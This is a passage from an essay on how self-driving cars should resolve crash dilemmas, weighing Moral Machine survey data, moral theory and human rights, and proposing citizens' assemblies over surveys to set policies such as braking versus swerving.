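Hölzer describes a compromise that Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed in 2021. They would first remove public preferences that reflect bias or a badly designed question, then compare the rest with ethical theories that have survived decades of criticism. The more a policy agrees with both, the stronger the case for it. Paulo and Kirchmair adopt this method in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* and add human rights as a tie-breaker.

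Paulo and Kirchmair apply their version to age. Participants in the Moral Machine strongly preferred sparing the young, but 61.1 per cent of those in Bigman and Gray's second study preferred treating young and old equally. Paulo and Kirchmair think moral theory is split as well, since a utilitarian might count the years of life each person has left while a Kantian would refuse to. Human rights law forbids discrimination, so they conclude that cars should ignore age.

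The method gives a less clear answer on whether to save the greater number. The public clearly favours saving the five. Theories that judge acts by their outcomes agree, but a constraint against harming people who were safe counts against doing so. Human rights would then have to break the tie. Kirchmair reads the European Convention as leaving the question open, while most German scholars think their constitution settles it. The tie-breaker would therefore give different results in different countries, or no result.

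Hölzer raises related doubts, the most serious being that Paulo and Kirchmair don't specify how to balance public opinion against moral theory when the two conflict. Anyone applying their method could reach the conclusion they wanted by adjusting how much weight opinion gets. Hölzer also argues that rights may rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to choose, and that rights may merely repeat a moral theory's claims, as the ban on age discrimination repeats the Kantian's objection.

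Still, the method can rule things out and make a vague preference more precise. Paulo and Kirchmair cite a study in which about 90 per cent of people thought it permissible to divert a trolley from several people to one, but only about 10 per cent approved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. They compare the bridge case to a crash in which an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, who can be saved only by sending a small car with a passenger inside into its path. They would allow a car to steer away from a larger group but would not allow this sacrifice, a distinction that surveys only about numbers would miss. They call the preference for protecting the larger group perhaps their most important finding, but they don't conclude that cars must save the greater number by any available means.

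Paulo and Kirchmair also want regulation to reduce risk above all, respect traffic rules and limit deliberate killing. Hölzer argues that braking by default satisfies these aims better than swerving. The people who answered the surveys didn't have to consider how unpredictable a swerve can be. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios contained no uncertainty, and visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die.

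Someone who told a survey that a car should save the five could therefore consistently vote for a law that makes cars brake in their lanes, if they learned that the software makes more than four mistaken swerves for every real case. In both answers, they would be trying to save the most lives.

### Surveys or citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly could give people that information before asking for their opinion. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens and a chair spent five weekends hearing evidence and debating. A similar assembly on self-driving cars could question engineers about braking distances and false alarms, hear Foot's argument and Kamm's, and discuss what happens to people who usually walk alone. If a tenth of the population usually walks alone, about ten of the 99 members would too. Unlike survey respondents, they could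 tell the others why they object to a rule that makes their own walks more dangerous.

The members could also vote on more useful questions than which group should die, such as what the value of *k* should be, how certain the software must be before it swerves, and whether people who cross on red should get less protection. Parliament could reject their advice, but it would have to explain why.

Assemblies have their own weaknesses. Ninety-nine people are too few to measure small differences in opinion, and people who give up several weekends to discuss traffic may not be typical. Whoever writes the briefing also has a lot of influence. When Bigman and Gray changed the wording of a single option, support for treating large and small groups equally fell by about 22 percentage points, and a weekend of presentations offers many more chances to steer the result. Organisers could reduce this risk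 by letting opponents of the swerve write half the material and by running a second assembly with different members and speakers. A large survey beforehand would show whether the members started with unusual views.

A citizens' assembly with only one weekend should probably discuss how close a car may pass to a cyclist rather than whether it should save five people over one. Azim Shariff, who worked on both the 2015 surveys and the Moral Machine, told Inside Science that driverless cars will constantly make decisions that "redistribute risk away from some people and towards others". Every cyclist and motorist has a stake in those decisions, which the surveys about certain death didn't cover.
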